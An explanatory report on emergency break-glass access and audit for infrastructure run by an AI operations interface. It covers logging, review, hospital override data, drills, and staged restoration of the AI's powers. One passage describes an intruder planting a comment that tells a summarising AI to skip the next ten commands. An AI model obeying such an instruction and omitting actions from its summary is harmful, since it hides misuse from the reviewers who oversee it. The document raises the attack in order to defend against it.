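The alert that the emergency path is open has to go out before the session starts, so that nobody in the session can block it. The alert also warns people if someone else is using their keys. If it names Priya as one of the two openers while she is asleep at home, she can report the theft once it wakes her. A phone call is more likely to wake her than an email.

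The gateways should send each entry to the log machine as soon as they record it. The machine's storage is *append-only*, meaning that it accepts new entries but offers no way to change or delete old ones. Each entry can also include a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so that altering an entry breaks the chain. Someone who took over the log machine could rebuild the whole chain, so the security staff should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to their own storage. The chain doesn't reveal entries that never arrived, so each gateway can also number its entries and send a short message every minute. Staff can then investigate if a number is missing or the messages stop.

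The log machine may fail during an emergency. If the gateway could not open without it, anyone who could disable the log could also close the emergency path. The gateway should instead store the entries locally and forward them later, while a second operator watches the session.

Recording the session helps, but a knowledgeable insider can evade it, as with any shell recording. The recording may also be incomplete even when everyone is honest. If Priya copies a repair script to a server and runs it, the recording shows the script's name but not what it did. The gateway should therefore keep a copy of every file that passes through it, and a separate program should compare each system's settings before and after the session. That comparison reveals a new account or an altered route, but not whether someone read data without changing it. Recordings can contain passwords and customer records,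 so few people should be able to watch them.

Operators should link each opening to an incident number, which software can check against the outside monitor's record of the outage. The ticket system may be down too, so the printed instructions should include a list of unused incident numbers.

A reason picked from a menu can tell a reviewer very little about why someone opened a record. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, covers a hospital in Porto where staff outside an authorised group had to give a reason before opening a patient's genetic report. They chose "urgency" for 40% of 3,071 such accesses. One person chose it for 134 of 137 reports, and another typed the same sentence 124 times.

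### Who reviews it

A reviewer has to understand what the operators did and be willing to criticise it, but the people who understand the work best are often the operators' friends. Barrett and colleagues note that an outside auditor also has a conflict of interest, since the auditor may want the company to hire them again.

Google divides the audit work, with teams reviewing their own emergency use, for example by going through the past week's cases at a team meeting. Colleagues know the work well enough to recognise suspicious actions that are well disguised, such as someone repeatedly using emergency access to reach an unusual resource they probably don't need. Having to explain each case to colleagues also encourages engineers to use the safer tools and improve them.

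A central group looks for intrusions. An attacker may take over an account in one team and use it to reach another, leaving only one or two odd actions in each. Neither team would see enough to be suspicious, but the central group sees both and might connect the actions. It can also add hidden alarms that few other people know about.

Each time the example company opens the emergency path, two operators who were not involved could review the session within a week, and security staff could separately compare it with events elsewhere. If the company opens the path only six times a year, it can review every session in full and avoid the false alerts of routine monitoring.

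Close review can also discourage legitimate access. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, cites two surveys of health staff. In one, 5.1% said they had at least once left information unread that they should have read, because the system would log it. In the other, 14.7% agreed at least partly that the thought of the log had kept them from reading such information. An operator who expects to be accused after every emergency may wait too long to open the fallback path. Reviewers should therefore start by asking what the operator needed, unless there is evidence of misuse.

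### Whether an AI may summarise the record

A 26-hour outage can leave reviewers with thousands of commands and messages. Reconstructing the response by hand is slow and often leaves gaps. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a Google system that reconstructs it from chat messages, incident notes and command-line entries. The system produces a chronological list of responders' actions, the tools they used and the causes they considered.

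Google also has engineers check some of the output. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, the system suggests which actions fixed it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects each suggestion. The engineer wants an accurate account, but a dishonest operator would willingly accept a summary that left something out.

An AI may summarise the emergency record, but reviewers shouldn't rely on the summary alone. Links from each statement to the original entries let them check those statements but don't help them find omissions. An intruder could cause an omission by typing a comment during the session with an instruction for the AI to ignore the next ten commands. Ordinary software should separately list every new account, permission change, scheduled job and file transfer, so that reviewers can check whether the summary covers them all.

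The summarising model should have read-only access to a copy of the record and no connection to the interface. If the company opened the path because it distrusted the interface, it shouldn't use the interface's own model to explain what happened.

### When overrides become routine

Hospitals have long used break-glass access to patient records. A doctor may urgently need the record of a patient not assigned to them, so the software lets staff override a refusal and logs the event. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of one hospital system and found that overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was so large and so many of the reasons staff gave for overrides were uninformative.

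*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* gives figures from what appears to be the same Norwegian study. Staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and about 45% of users had done so.

Later Norwegian figures separate real emergencies from other overrides. Many hospitals there have one override for emergencies and another for legitimate work that the access rules didn't foresee. Hystad reports figures for both types at eight hospitals that Røstad studied, and adds new data from the hospital trust Sørlandet sykehus.

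| Where and when | Overrides for unforeseen work | Emergency overrides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight hospitals in central Norway, one month | 54,096 | 67 |
| Sørlandet sykehus, August and September 2013 | 33,397 | 180 |

According to Hystad, the 54,096 overrides made up 17% of all record views. That percentage is less reliable than the counts, because the percentage given for emergency overrides implies a much smaller total. With either total, emergencies account for very few of the overrides.

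At Sørlandet, the most common reason for overrides was internal control and quality assurance, at about 30% of the total. Secretaries averaged about 20 overrides each over the two months, compared with fewer than eight for senior doctors. These overrides look like ordinary office work that the access rules did not allow.

The Porto hospital had a similar problem. Portuguese law limits genetic reports to a defined group of specialists, so the hospital drew up a list of authorised users. After it introduced the override in May 2009, 91% of attempts to open these reports came from people who weren't on the list. Among the reasons staff typed themselves, the most common (52%) was that they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test. Some of these doctors probably belonged on the list, and Ferreira and colleagues recommend reviewing it.

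The warning did have an effect, since people outside the group gave up in 45% of their attempts. Ferreira and colleagues count these as prevented unauthorised accesses, but the logs don't show how many of those people needed the report. If the override were more unpleasant to use, operators could give up and leave a fault unrepaired.

Frequent overrides also make misuse hard to find. Hystad describes a trial at Oslo University Hospital in which software screened about 7.3 million record views for unusual patterns. It gave 150 of them an especially high score, and managers followed up 29. Yet in surveys, 13.6% to 17.6% of health staff admitted reading confidential information without a professional reason. The software may have missed much of this.

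The remedy is to find out what people use the override for and let them do it through the normal path. Røstad and Edsberg found the informative reasons in the log a good starting point. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on automated medicine cabinets, describes the same approach. Nurses who override a cabinet bypass the pharmacist's check, and one way to reduce such overrides is to have doctors write prescriptions on time.

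Giving a common override its own label doesn't fix the cause. Røstad recommended six new reasons for staff to choose from, covering cases such as a patient who is on the ward but registered incorrectly. The software at Sørlandet offered equivalents of four of them, yet staff there still used more than 16,000 overrides a month and asked for more reasons. To fix the cause, the system would have had to grant access automatically in the cases those reasons covered. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concludes that access rules should follow the way care is organised.

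The example company's path is much harder to open than a hospital record, so operators are unlikely to use it thousands of times. Suppose four of its six openings in a year happen because the gate refuses network repairs whenever it can't read the state of a system. The company should then add a limited network repair to the gate's list, with a second person's approval, and expect about two openings the next year. As a simple rule, it could start such a change whenever operators open the path twice in six months for the same kind of repair. The reviewers should also check that the repeated repair was necessary, since an insider could use a familiar excuse to hide misuse.

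### Drills

If emergencies are rare, operators will get little practice at handling them. AWS recommends a *tabletop exercise* every quarter, in which operators go through the emergency instructions step by step, without carrying them out, to find missing steps and outdated references. Twice a year, they should carry out the manual procedures in an environment separate from production to find problems they would miss by only reading the instructions. The company should then correct the instructions, including the offline copies.

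AWS also warns against procedures that only one or two people can perform. If only one pair of the eight authorised operators took part in each full drill, each operator would practise only once every two years. The company could instead have all four pairs do each drill on different days, which would also show whether the instructions work for people who didn't write them.

A test environment can't prove that the real path works. The test database might accept the gateway's certificate while the live one rejects it because someone changed a setting. The company should also open the real path twice a year with read-only access and log in to all 12 systems. These drills need the same alerts, record and review as any other opening, because an attacker who knew the date of a drill could hide among the expected logins.

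Cloudflare began with small-team exercises on its new emergency pathways, then held an engineering-wide drill with more than 200 people on 7 April 2026. It relies on automation to keep the pathways working and on drills to give engineers the "muscle memory" to use them under pressure. It also created a communications team for major incidents and had it practise customer updates. Cloudflare's account shows that practice on this scale is possible, but it doesn't show how much the drill helped because it gives no times or failures.

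The example company should record how long each pair takes to enter a first command and compare the times with its 15-minute target. Some drills should be harder than the written plan. The organiser could tell the first operator on the call list not to answer, or announce halfway through that the chat tool has failed. Operators should also practise shutting out the executor during different kinds of work, not only restarts.

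### Whether operators should keep their manual skills

Google and AWS give different advice about how much manual skill people should keep. Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google argue that as AI takes over low-level repairs, trying to preserve "unscalable manual intervention skills" is counterproductive. They want engineers to become architects who set limits on agents, check the data used to evaluate them and govern their behaviour. AWS wants operators to be trained and confident in manual procedures, so that an agent failure leads to a short period of manual work instead of a long outage.

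Google's position is strongest where manual work couldn't keep up. Nobody can repair thousands of machines by typing commands on each, and practising that takes time away from improving safeguards. But even at the level of autonomy where Google's agents act without approval, people still handle unfamiliar incidents that take several steps. If agents handle all the easy incidents, engineers will face only the difficult ones, with less recent practice.

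AWS's advice suits the example company better because its operators can realistically repair 12 systems by hand, and the emergency path is useless if they can't. The eight operators who can use the path should be able to find out which system has failed, restart a service, revert a configuration, correct a route and shut out the executor. Not all 40 operators need to remember every command. Two days of practice a year for each of the eight would take 16 working days.

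Drills can also show how quickly these skills fade at this company. If operators who practised a repair last month finish it in ten minutes, while those who last did it a year ago take 25, the company should practise more often or simplify the repair tools. Operators can send some routine requests through the form that bypasses the model. This gives them regular practice in choosing the exact operation and target, though not in working without the gate.

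Engineers in Google's proposed role need some of the same knowledge. To write a rule that blocks a dangerous restart, or to approve a restart at night, they have to understand what a restart does to the service.

### Closing the path

The AI shouldn't automatically regain its powers when the interface starts working again. AWS recommends writing the conditions for returning to automated operation into the emergency instructions. Staff then don't have to work them out when they are tired from handling the emergency.

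At the example company, operators should first finish or safely pause their manual repairs. The gateway then closes every emergency session, including connections that outlasted their certificates. It revokes any certificates that are still valid, and staff turn off the gateway's network route. They also search the 12 systems for accounts, scheduled jobs and firewall exceptions created during the emergency.

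The company should replace any password that an operator typed or saw, and the last-resort credential if someone broke its seal. It doesn't need to replace hardware keys after every use, because the secret inside them never leaves the device. After a suspected intrusion, it also needs to issue new credentials for the executor and install a fresh copy of the interface's software before the executor can connect again.

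When the AI comes back online, its information about the systems will be out of date. Suppose its last reading before the outage showed both payments replicas carrying traffic under version 7 of the configuration, and Priya has since moved all traffic to replica 1 and installed version 8. If the AI resumes with the old information, it may propose undoing her repair.

The interface should therefore start in read-only mode, take fresh readings and list every difference from its last known state. Staff compare that list with the emergency record. Version 8 has a matching entry under Priya's name, so they accept it. If a new database account has no matching entry, someone may have forgotten to record it, or an intruder may have created it. Staff should find out which before they restore the executor's access. This comparison is another reason to keep the emergency record where an intruder in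 the interface can't change it.

### Unfinished tasks and the first retry

The interface may have stopped partway through several requests. An action may have succeeded even though the confirmation never arrived, so repeating everything that looks unfinished is dangerous.

Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* examines this problem after the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026. The outage lasted about 24 hours and affected several services, including Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Customers had to decide for themselves when to resume work. According to the article, Microsoft said the cause was technical and involved neither a cyberattack nor an AI agent.

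The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online payments and some application forms closed over the weekend, even as Microsoft began restoring its services. It reopened them one at a time after checks, and all were working by Monday afternoon, 16 November. Residents could still pay at the counter, which made the delay easier to accept.

The article gives a hypothetical example of a dangerous retry, in which a hospital's purchasing agent orders medical supplies just before its connection fails. The supplier accepts the order, but the agent never receives the confirmation. A staff member phones the supplier and learns that the boxes are already on a truck. When the connection returns, the agent still has the order marked as awaiting confirmation, and retrying without checking could cause a second shipment. Stopping all orders would also be risky, because other supplies may be urgent.

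Software can avoid some duplicates if its operations are *idempotent*, meaning that repeating one has no further effect. Setting storage to 150 GB is idempotent, but adding 50 GB isn't, because running it twice adds 100 GB. If each request has its own number, the target system can also ignore repeats of requests it has already processed. This works only while the system keeps the numbers, so one that deletes them after 24 hours would accept a duplicate after a 26-hour outage.

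Even an idempotent action can be wrong to retry if people have made changes in the meantime. If Priya raised the storage to 200 GB by hand during the outage, a retry of "set storage to 150 GB" would try to shrink it.

Staff should therefore settle each unfinished task by checking the target system itself. The table applies this to Priya's request to restart replica 2.

| What staff find | What they do with the task |
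| --- | --- |
| The replica restarted, but the executor never received the confirmation | Mark it as complete |
| Priya restarted the replica through the emergency path | Mark it as complete and link it to the emergency record |
| The interface moved traffic away but never restarted the replica | Cancel the old plan and have the model propose a new one from fresh readings |
| Nothing happened | Ask Priya whether she still wants the restart |
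| The evidence is unclear | Hold the task until someone who knows the system has investigated |

The interface should also cancel every approval from before the outage, so Priya will need a new approval if she still wants the restart. The AI can collect evidence for each row, but a person should decide on any action that would do harm if it happened twice. After an intrusion, staff can't trust the interface's list of unfinished tasks and should work from the target systems and the separate record.

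The company can then restore the AI's powers in stages, much as Hamilton reopened its services. The AI might begin by proposing actions on one group of three systems, with a person approving each action. If those actions work, staff add the other groups. The last step is to restore the AI's permission to act without approval. Staff should also release the operators' waiting requests gradually to avoid an overload.

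Eurasia Review suggests a test that customers can ask a supplier to run. The supplier simulates an order that goes through but returns no confirmation, an employee verifies the order by another route, and the agent then reconnects. The next shift should be able to establish what happened and end up with exactly one authorised purchase. The example company could end each full drill with a similar test, disconnecting the executor just after it restarts a test replica and checking that it doesn't restart the replica again when it reconnects.
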